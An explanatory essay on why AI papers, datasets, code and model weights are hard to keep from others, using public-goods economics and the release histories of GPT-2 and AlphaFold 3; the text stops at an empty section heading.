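# Why Published AI Papers, Datasets and Code Are Hard to Control

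## What excludability means for papers, data, code and models

Excludability is the degree to which the holder of a good can keep other people from using it. The term comes from public economics, where it helps explain why markets supply some goods readily and others hardly at all. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI research mostly produces files: papers, datasets, code and the weights of trained models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a file can copy it for almost nothing, so a developer who wants to limit its use, whether for profit, safety, privacy or national security, needs some other way to control it than the expense of copying.

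Since 2019, developers, universities and governments have tried several ways to limit who can use AI papers, data, code and models. Some withheld files or released them late, some gave access only to approved applicants, and others withdrew files after release or restricted them by law. How well these measures work depends partly on the file and partly on what a user needs besides the file.

### Rivalry and excludability

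Economists pair excludability with rivalry, the degree to which one person's use of a good leaves less of it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number of people can enjoy. Its examples for excludability are land and street lighting. A landowner can fence a field, but a resident who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from using its light.

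In its modern form the idea of a non-rivalrous good goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described "collective consumption goods", which one person can consume without subtracting from anyone else's consumption. His paper took up just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*, notes. Textbooks often credit Samuelson with the whole of the current definition, on which a public good is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, gives the credit to Richard Musgrave, a German-born economist who made his career in the United States. Musgrave first joined the two criteria in 1969, and in 1973 he and Peggy Musgrave drew up the two-by-two table that most students now meet. With AI examples filled in, it looks like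 this:

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a processor for training models | Club good: a model that a company runs on its own servers for subscribers |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: the capacity of a free website from which AI developers' programs collect text | Public good: a published paper that describes a training method |

Two of these placements need explaining. The website's operator could in principle block the collecting programs, but telling them apart from human readers may cost more than the capacity it saves. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, makes a similar point about a parking space at a shopping centre, which is effectively non-excludable because policing it costs too much relative to its value. The subscription model is non-rivalrous only up to a point. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026)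 gives each hosted language model a congestion threshold, beyond which additional users get in one another's way, and classes such models as "quasi-public goods".

### What makes a good more or less excludable

For Romer, rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and the legal system. His example is computer code, which its owner can make excludable through a law against copying or through encryption. A good can therefore move from one box of the table to another without itself changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that radio broadcasts were once a public good because broadcasters could not easily stop anyone from tuning in, and that digital technology has changed this. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because governments prosecute theft. If either condition lapsed, owners would struggle to stop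 other people from taking their cars.

Secrecy is the simplest way to exclude others from AI outputs. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and never publishes its training code doesn't need a court to keep others from using them. But secrecy tends to fail all at once. After a single copy reaches a public file-sharing network, everyone who downloads it can pass it on, and the company can no longer control access from one place. Employees also take what they know to their next job, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes this movement of staff as one of the ordinary ways information spreads.

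The law can penalize copying a file, but it doesn't make the file harder to copy. The penalty matters only if the rights holder can find the people responsible, a court has authority over them, and pursuing them costs less than the file is worth. Some legal controls also deliberately exempt certain material. American export controls, for example, exempt information already available to the public.

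Technical barriers include encryption and, for models, hosting. A customer of a hosted model sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without getting access to the weights. No such barrier is absolute, nor does it need to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that any fence around land can be climbed. A fence works mostly by signalling what the owner wants and making entry harder. An application form for a dataset works similarly. It turns away people who lack the patience to fill it in or are unwilling to lie on it, and its effect then depends on whether the dataset's holder will act against someone who breaks the terms.

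### Three meanings of "public good"

Writers on AI use "public good" in at least three senses, and a claim that holds in one often fails in another. In economics, a public good is one that is non-rivalrous and non-excludable, regardless of who supplies it or how it affects people. The economist Mishan, in *Favourable spillovers*, preferred "collective good", arguing that "public good" suggests things the state provides, such as courts and highways, and has misled economists as well as beginners. The word "good" doesn't imply approval either, so a leaked model that helps swindlers write convincing emails can be a public good in the economic sense.

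The United Nations and development banks use the term "digital public good" for openly licensed software, data, models, standards and content that meet certain safeguards and advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and improving health, education and the environment. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies candidates against a published standard. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what an AI system would need to qualify. At the time of the study, none had been certified. Officials of the Asian Development Bank, which funded the work, write in a foreword that the standard requires a product to be open and to do no harm, but fully releasing a model's training data and weights may make misuse easier.

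In the third, everyday sense, a public good is something that serves the public. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, uses the term this way in another foreword to the same study. He says that "open" describes a system's licence and "public good" describes whom the system benefits. His point is that an openly licensed system can stay out of reach of the people who need it most.

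A model can be public in one sense but not in another. A hospital may run a diagnostic model that greatly helps its patients but never share the weights outside the hospital, so the public benefits from a fully excludable good. A company may post weights on the open web under a licence that forbids commercial use. Those weights are close to an economic public good, since hardly anything stops a person from downloading and running them, but the licence would fail any ordinary test of open source.

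### Why information is hard to sell

Arrow showed that information is hard to sell because a buyer does not know what it is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Even if he pays based on what similar information has been worth in the past, he can then reproduce it at little or no cost and sell it in competition with the original owner. The owner could avoid this by keeping the information secret and using it alone, but others might have been able to make better use of it.

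Arrow thought legal protection helps only in part, because using information productively reveals at least some of it, and courts have great difficulty saying where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. He also saw a conflict between sharing information efficiently and rewarding its production, which no legal design removes. When passing information on costs nothing, the efficient policy is to give it to everyone free, but then there is no reward for producing it. Property rights supply the reward, but to the extent that they succeed, too few people use the information.

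A developer can avoid part of Arrow's problem by hosting its model. It sells use of the model but keeps the weights, so customers can try the model and judge its value without getting a copy. However, each answer contains some information about the model, and competitors can collect answers in bulk and train their own model on them, a technique called distillation.

Romer approached the matter from the side of production. He imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need a second design. Had it put 20,000 hours into the design and arrived at a 30-megabyte drive, then doubling the factory and the workforce as well would have given it three times the original storage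 capacity for twice the inputs. With A for the non-rival inputs such as designs, X for the rival ones such as factories and workers, F for output and λ for any multiple greater than one, the example reads:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), and so, if A is productive, F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

In a fully competitive market, the price of a drive falls to the cost of making one more. At that price, the firm's revenue exactly covers the factory and the workers, leaving nothing for the engineers who designed the drive. Either somebody outside the market must pay for the design, as governments do with basic research, or the firm must charge more than the cost of production, which it can do only if it has some power to stop others from using the design. Romer therefore described technology as a non-rival, partially excludable good. In a later paper, he described non-rivalry in terms of the storage medium, as a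 high cost for the first unit and zero cost for every one after it.

A developer pays to train a model once, and the weights can then serve any number of users, though each use still takes electricity and processor time. If rivals could take the weights on the day of release and offer the same service, competition would push the price toward the cost of running the model, and the developer would not recover the cost of training. A commercial developer therefore has a reason to keep the weights secret even if it isn't worried about misuse.

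### What a user needs besides the file

With one exception, research outputs are similarly cheap to copy, but they differ a good deal in what a copy is worth on its own.

| Output | Cost of one more copy | What else a user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Almost nothing | The training to understand it, and data, staff and computing power to act on it |
| Dataset | Almost nothing, apart from storage and transfer if it is very large | Software to process it, and computing power to train a model on it |
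| Code | Almost nothing | Suitable hardware, other software it relies on, and often the original data and settings |
| Weights | Almost nothing, apart from storage and transfer | Code that loads them, processors that can run them, and staff to adapt them to a task |
| Tacit knowledge | Months or years of practice for each new person | That person's working time, and equipment to work with |

The exception is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and that papers and code do not fully record. An engineer who has trained many large models may know which settings to change first when a run becomes unstable, or which data to throw out, without having written it down. Romer's comparison of a design with the ability to add explains why such knowledge spreads slowly. Teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first, a person who can add cannot be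 in two places at once, and the skill is lost when that person dies, whereas a design survives. Skills are therefore rivalrous and mostly excludable. A company that employs the engineer has the use of her skills during her working day and its competitors do not, but only for as long as she stays.

Computing power is scarce in a more familiar way. A processor can do only so much work in an hour, its owner can lock the building, and a second one costs about as much as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from particular steam engines, which are private goods. Weights that anyone can download are like the idea, while a running model is like a particular engine because it needs computing power.

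Open-source software has supplied public goods, in the economic sense, in other fields, but Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open releases alone will not do so for AI. A user can run an ordinary software library on whatever computer they have, but a large model takes thousands of specialised processors to train and a continuing supply of them to answer questions. Companies also often keep private the later stages of training and the surrounding software that make a model useful. Without these resources, Tan and colleagues write, open weights are "inert" for most people. They compare this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers have to hire a guide to find anything.

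They also doubt that the supply of open models is secure. In late May 2025, users of the hosting site Hugging Face were downloading one of Meta's Llama models about 6 million times a month. They were downloading Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, 900,000 times a month, and a model from OLMo, another fully open project, 29,000 times. The popular models came from companies that could stop releasing them or tighten the licence at any time. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for computing power, later-stage training and hosting, and to place them under public control.

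Commercial hosts already run open models for anyone who pays, often cheaply, so users don't need their own hardware. Tan and colleagues respond that such services can disappear and licences can change. That is a reasonable concern for a hospital or a school that needs a service to last, but it is weaker support for the claim that open models are excludable. When someone cannot afford a processor, the developer who released the weights is not the one keeping the model from him, and cannot use the shortage to choose who runs it. Revoking a licence also doesn't delete the copies already on other people's disks. Tan and colleagues themselves say that people can run far more on consumer hardware than they once could. Their argument still supports the narrower claim that anyone can copy an open file but only people with the machines and the skill gain the capability. Anyone who hopes to restrict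 a capability therefore has more reason to focus on processors and people, since both are much easier to withhold than a file already in circulation.

### Copying and reproduction

An output can spread when someone copies its files or reproduces it. Reproducing it means building an equivalent independently, from a description or just from knowing that it is possible.

A single person with access can pass a file on, deliberately or by accident. The copy works exactly like the original and has the same faults. People can also use it to make derivatives, which are new datasets, models or programs that retain part of an earlier one. These derivatives remain even if the first holder deletes the original, and their users may not know where the material came from.

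Developers can reproduce a result without access to the original files. Arrow gives the example of elaborate tests showing that a certain metal withstands great heat. A second inventor hears of this and begins testing chemically related metals. He is using the discovery to decide where to look, even though he has copied nothing. Arrow thought that a patent system able to charge him for this would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". AI developers are in the second inventor's position whenever a competitor announces that a larger model, or a new kind of training data, has solved a previously unsolved problem. They then know that the approach is worth funding. They still have to pay for staff, data and computing power, but they can skip the dead ends that the first developer had to explore.

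A measure that prevents copying may not prevent re-creation, and vice versa. A well-guarded server protects a model's weights from theft, but a competitor can still work from the published paper. Leaving important details out of the paper slows the competitor down but doesn't help once the weights have leaked. Copyright similarly restrains people who copy a program but not those who write an equivalent one independently. A patent can bind independent inventors too, but the applicant has to publish the method to get one.

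A leak makes the capability available within hours to everyone with suitable hardware, while reproduction takes months or longer. Researchers have tried to measure how far open models trail closed ones. Distillation has features of both routes. The imitator trains a new model, as in reproduction, but needs a large supply of the original's answers. The company that hosts the original keeps some control because it can refuse to serve accounts it suspects, provided it can tell an imitator from an ordinary heavy user.

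### Why firms publish, and why they hold back

Companies publish research even though keeping it exclusive could help pay for it. They do so partly because researchers build careers on work that other researchers can read, so an employer that forbids publication will lose some of the best candidates. A result that outsiders can check also does more for a laboratory's reputation than a press release. When outside programmers write tools for a company's model or file format, that format can become the standard, and customers will already have tools that work with the company's later products. Outsiders also improve what they use. Tan and colleagues list evaluations, tools, datasets and training techniques among volunteers' contributions, and complain that much of the value goes to large firms, including laboratories that keep their own models closed.

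Zhang and Zhang put the choice into a formal model. A firm picks a level of excludability, E, and keeps raising it until the immediate profit from closing off a little more just equals what it loses in future growth:

∂π/∂E = λ_Q |∂Q̇/∂E| + λ_T |∂Ṫ/∂E| + λ_R |∂Ṙ/∂E|

π is profit, and Q, T and R are the firm's users, technology and reputation. A dot marks a quantity's growth rate, and its λ is the value to the firm, over time, of having a little more of it. Technology appears on the cost side because in this model a more open firm absorbs more of what others discover. Zhang and Zhang conclude that firms left to themselves will exclude more than is best for society, because they ignore benefits to other people.

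The equation sets out the considerations clearly, but its terms are very hard to measure. Zhang and Zhang try to measure them with an index of how far a model resembles a public good, on which OpenAI's models fall from 0.86 for GPT-2 (2019) to 0.37 for GPT-4 (2023). The direction is plausible, but the exact scores deserve little weight because the index relies on rough proxies. For non-rivalry, it uses limits on how often customers may query a hosted model, together with counts of users or downloads. On that basis, Meta's Llama scores 1.00 and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 0.30, although anyone can download the weights of either without leaving less for others.

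Free-riding discourages publication. A free rider benefits from a good without contributing to its cost, and the incentive to free-ride is strongest when nobody can be excluded. Desmarais-Tremblay traces the first clear account of the problem in English to a 1939 footnote by Musgrave. When many people pay for a service, one of them can contribute less without noticeably changing the supply or provoking the others, but if they all reason this way, the service shrinks. Some writers before Musgrave had treated free riders as a "pathological" minority.

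The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-person example that also works with two AI companies. An open model would be worth 100 to each company and cost 150 to build. If both contribute, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 while the other gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains or loses anything. Each company does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the model never gets built, although both would have preferred to share the cost.

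This result assumes that a contributor gets nothing out of contributing except the model itself. Musgrave did not believe that people act purely from self-interest, and the assumption can fail even for a self-interested company, because recruits, reputation and outside improvements go mainly to the company that publishes. If this private gain is worth less than 50 in the example, neither company builds, as before. If it is worth more than 75, both contribute. Between those values, each company builds only if it expects the other not to. One of them then pays the full 150 and publishes, while the other uses the model for free and gains more.

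## GPT-2, 2019: the method published, the model held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. Even on topics common in its training data, only about half its samples were reasonable.

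OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 and came with a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. But it explained that it had built the dataset from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users.

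OpenAI held the model back because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, and claimed only that holding the model back would limit how many organisations did so at first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

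### Staged release

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish progressively larger versions of the model and study the effects of each before publishing the next.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data |
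| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's first posts gave the sizes of the three smaller versions of GPT-2 as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. When it released the 345-million version, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with it, the demand for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model of that size, so withholding it would achieve little. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected partners in AI and security research.

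*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, says the purpose of delaying release is to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also warns that partners who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, or outsiders may suspect them of holding back. The report therefore proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

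Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased versions secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left little time for research into the model's social effects, which generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

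### Reproductions in Munich and at Brown

GPT-2's weights did not leak, so anyone outside the partnerships who wanted the full model early had to rebuild it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt it. OpenAI found these conversations difficult because they involved proprietary systems.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free use of the most expensive part, a large cluster of its TPU processors, through a programme for researchers. Leahy had never used TPUs or built a model of GPT-2's type before.

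His model turned out to be far weaker than GPT-2. In a later *Addendum* he gives both models' perplexity on three standard collections of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model rates as equally likely to come next, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

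Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could. But the paper left out training details, such as how quickly the weights should change as training went on, and he had to guess them. He had also tested the model partly on text it had already seen in training, which hid its weakness from him until OpenAI helped him check. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, but he thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He held the model back that summer and, according to the notes with his code, released it only after OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in November.

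Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, got much closer. They too had no experience with language models. They started from the published code of Grover, a similar model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate and detect fake news, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They rebuilt the dataset by collecting Reddit links, using OpenAI's rule as a guide. In August, days after OpenAI published its half-size version, they released both the model and the dataset, which gave the public working substitutes for everything OpenAI had withheld in February.

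In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report "similar perplexities over most datasets", which makes their model a close equivalent of GPT-2 but not a copy. They couldn't tell whether they had filtered the web pages as OpenAI had, and OpenAI did not answer their questions about the model and its evaluation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it is only indirect evidence of how convincingly the model writes.

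They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided free. Processors are easier to withhold than files, but OpenAI did not control Google's, and Leahy recalls that Google gave him access without any rigorous application. A student with an academic affiliation therefore needed much less than $50,000.

The price of matching GPT-2's performance has since fallen sharply. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that OpenAI's training run would have cost about $43,000 in 2019, using 32 TPUs for seven days at $8 an hour each. By January 2026, the developer of nanochat, a small open-source training program, could spend about three hours and $73 training a model that exceeded GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. This comparison is based on reaching a given score, not rebuilding the same model, and neither figure includes staff time or failed attempts.

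### What OpenAI learned during the delay

OpenAI's partners used the time to test how convincing the model's text was and how easily the model could be misused. Sarah Kreps at Cornell University and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the result does not apply to the model's unfiltered output.

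In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from different sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model in November. By then it seems to have been withholding little, because anyone had been able to download the 774-million version since August, and readers found its text almost as believable.

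The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and showed that they could produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone was using it that way. It admitted that it could not know of every threat.

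Detecting the model's text proved hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Small error rates matter because large platforms handle so much genuine writing. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 50,000 in every million, while one with a 0.01% error rate would flag 100. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgement and information about where a text came from.

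### Did the delay hold back detection?

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed attempts to reproduce it, because models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising the text they produced.

OpenAI's conduct partly supports him. It published the full weights in November, saying it wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output. It had also found that further training on a particular kind of text made a model's writing harder to detect. Until then, researchers outside the partnerships could not study that problem on the full model because they did not have its weights.

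The delay hampered some detection work but did not stop it. From May, researchers without the weights could download about 250,000 texts for each model size and sampling method, including the full model, and train a detector on them. Meanwhile, the University of Texas at Austin, one of OpenAI's partners, was studying how further training affected detection.

Nobody measured how much faster detection or reproduction would have gone with an immediate release, so Cohen's comparison is a judgement. A full-size model did stay out of general circulation for about six months, until the Brown release, but it is much less certain that the delay prevented any harm. The 774-million-parameter version was public from August, and OpenAI had seen no clear misuse by November. Either GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, or people were misusing it where OpenAI could not see.

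### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Many participants in the debate borrowed terms from computer security. OpenAI called its plan "responsible disclosure", the name for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted on the website fast.ai the day after the announcement, uses "zero-day" in its title, the term for flaws that defenders have had no time to fix. Gokaslan thought OpenAI's delay was too long, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

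Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison is misleading. In their account, publication adds little to attackers' abilities if they would discover the knowledge anyway or get it from one another, or if they lack the skill or equipment to use it. Publication therefore most helps people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it.

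Who benefits most depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific insight is most useful to skilled teams that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled people, because experts can reconstruct it from the paper. Model weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

The developer next estimates how much publication would help defenders. Again, it adds nothing if they already have the knowledge, and a public warning is redundant if the danger is obvious. Defenders also need an effective defence, enough people to work on it, and an affordable way to get it to everyone at risk. If publication helps defenders more than attackers, it reduces misuse. A developer can repeat the comparison for each form of release, such as a paper alone, a paper with code, or weights for selected researchers. The framework covers only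 deliberate misuse, so benefits to science or the economy may still justify publication that increases misuse.

Disclosing software flaws does well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also likely to find a flaw themselves, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Publication favors attackers even more in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

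Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, and no software update can change that. A company could screen its calls for synthetic speech, but this might mean monitoring private conversations and wrongly flagging many of them. Attackers can also adapt. The team behind Grover found that after a detector had filtered its output, the text that got through was harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

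The framework helps explain why both sides had a reasonable case on GPT-2. The paper already gave well-equipped groups what they needed, whether they were foreign governments planning disinformation or social networks defending against it. The weights mattered most to people who could run a large model but not train one, including small-time spammers and independent researchers working on detection.

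### Publishing what others will publish anyway

Gokaslan and colleagues justified their release partly by arguing that many people could reproduce GPT-2, so one more public model would change little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning because the prediction that someone else will soon publish comes true if every researcher acts on it. They ask researchers to consider instead what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

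Leahy reached a similar view. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers, including policy director Jack Clark, did not persuade him to withhold his model. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasoning that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. A commenter replied that his decision was purely symbolic because the model barely worked. Leahy had worried that someone could use the model as a shortcut to a better one, but he had also said that its quality did not affect his main argument.

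An appeal to the whole field works only if enough groups comply, and several did. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington initially gave the weights of the larger Grover models only to researchers who asked by email, then released them openly some months later. Salesforce, however, published its model at once. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later said they were dangerous, and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

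Even people who approved of caution had mixed opinions of the experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent for later projects. Clark defended it on similar grounds, saying the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start producing them. He returned to the decision five years later, when he worked at Anthropic, another AI laboratory. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing forecasts of AI risk to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose money by acting too early.

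## AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, 2024 to 2026: results published without the code or the recipe

In May 2024, Alphabet's AI laboratory Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. The paper described the model at length, but the companies withheld the code and the weights.

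OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but the motive for withholding AlphaFold 3's code was at least partly commercial. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, spoke of balancing scientists' access to the model against Alphabet's wish to "pursue commercial drug discovery" through Isomorphic. Two years later, Isomorphic announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, and disclosed much less about it. Outside teams have tried to rebuild both systems.

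### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

A protein is a chain built from 20 types of amino acid and folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, a protein in muscle, has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the iron stores oxygen until the muscle needs it. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket of this kind. Measuring a protein's shape is much harder than reading the sequence of its amino acids. The conventional method is to grow a crystal of the protein and analyse how X-rays scatter off it, which can take months or years.

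AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicted a protein's shape from its sequence accurately enough to earn its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. AlphaFold 3 also predicts the shape that several molecules form together, including proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. The user enters the sequences and a line of text describing any small molecule. The model returns 3D coordinates for every atom, along with estimates of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

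*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main stages. The first network computes how each part of the complex relates to every other part. The second starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure emerges, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Because the starting positions are random, repeated runs give different structures, and the user can keep the one with the highest confidence score. For antibodies attached to their targets, the predictions were still improving at 1,000 runs.

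The paper tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 known structures of proteins bound to small molecules. A prediction counted as correct if the small molecule's atoms were within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions, by a standard average. AlphaFold 3 did far better than established docking programs, even though those programs receive part of the solved structure as input, which AlphaFold 3 does not.

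AlphaFold 3 still makes chemical errors. In the same test, 4.4% of its predictions got chirality wrong, the property that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. It sometimes makes atoms overlap, or predicts an ordered structure for a stretch of protein that has none. Its predictions are also static, while real molecules move. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, warned that a good structure does not lead directly to a drug or show whether the drug will pass toxicity tests.

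### What the paper disclosed

Abramson and colleagues included pseudocode, network diagrams, a list of the inputs and tables of training settings in the paper's supplement. Pseudocode sets out an algorithm step by step for human readers, but a computer cannot run it. All the scientific data behind the model came from public sources. The most important was the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of about 200,000 structures that scientists have measured.

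This was much more than OpenAI had published about GPT-2, whose paper omitted basic training settings that Connor Leahy had to guess. A capable team now knew what to build and what to train it on, but still had to write the software, prepare the data and pay for the training. Without the weights, it also could not examine the original model to see where its own version differed.

Everyone else could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial purposes and at first for no more than ten predictions a day. The site accepted small molecules only from a fixed list, so chemists could not use it to predict how a new compound would bind to a protein, although the ability to make such predictions was one of the paper's central claims.

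### The protest and *Nature*'s reasons

On 14 May, six days after publication, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues sent *Nature* a letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, objecting that nobody outside the companies could verify the results or build on them. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The researchers estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software of similar accuracy would take "months of effort". They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but said this level of disclosure suited a company website, not a scientific journal. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of the month.

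The complaint about building on the work drew on experience with AlphaFold 2, whose code was open. Dunbrack pointed out that other researchers had used it to run predictions in bulk, set up specialised servers and adapt the method to particular kinds of protein, none of which DeepMind had offered itself. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, added that studying where a model fails requires its weights. He and his group had run an experiment that a website would not have allowed. They retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 only on proteins with one kind of fold, the helix, and found that the copy could still predict the rough geometry of another kind, the sheet.

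*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch for *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* that the journal seeks openness but accepts that some code will stay closed, and that it weighs many factors, including biosecurity. When code stays closed, she said, the journal works with authors on alternatives that support reproduction, such as pseudocode. An editorial later argued that private companies pay for most of the world's research but do not publish most of it in journals, so journals should help them submit their work for review.

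The biosecurity argument is weak in this case. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, said the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the model's benefits to science far outweighed its small additional risk. Skipper did not say that biosecurity was the deciding reason, and an editor might reasonably be more cautious than a developer. But the journal's compromise, like OpenAI's first release of GPT-2, mostly restricts people who could run a model but not build one.

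The editorial's argument is stronger, because a journal that insists on code may lose the paper. One Retraction Watch reader made the same point, preferring restricted publication to an advance that a company keeps entirely secret. AlQuraishi objected that *Nature* expects academics to supply their code, so a waiver for companies creates a double standard and may weaken the norm for everyone. Each side was partly right, since the pseudocode let other scientists rebuild the model, but peer reviewers had approved claims they could not test.

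### A release on DeepMind's terms

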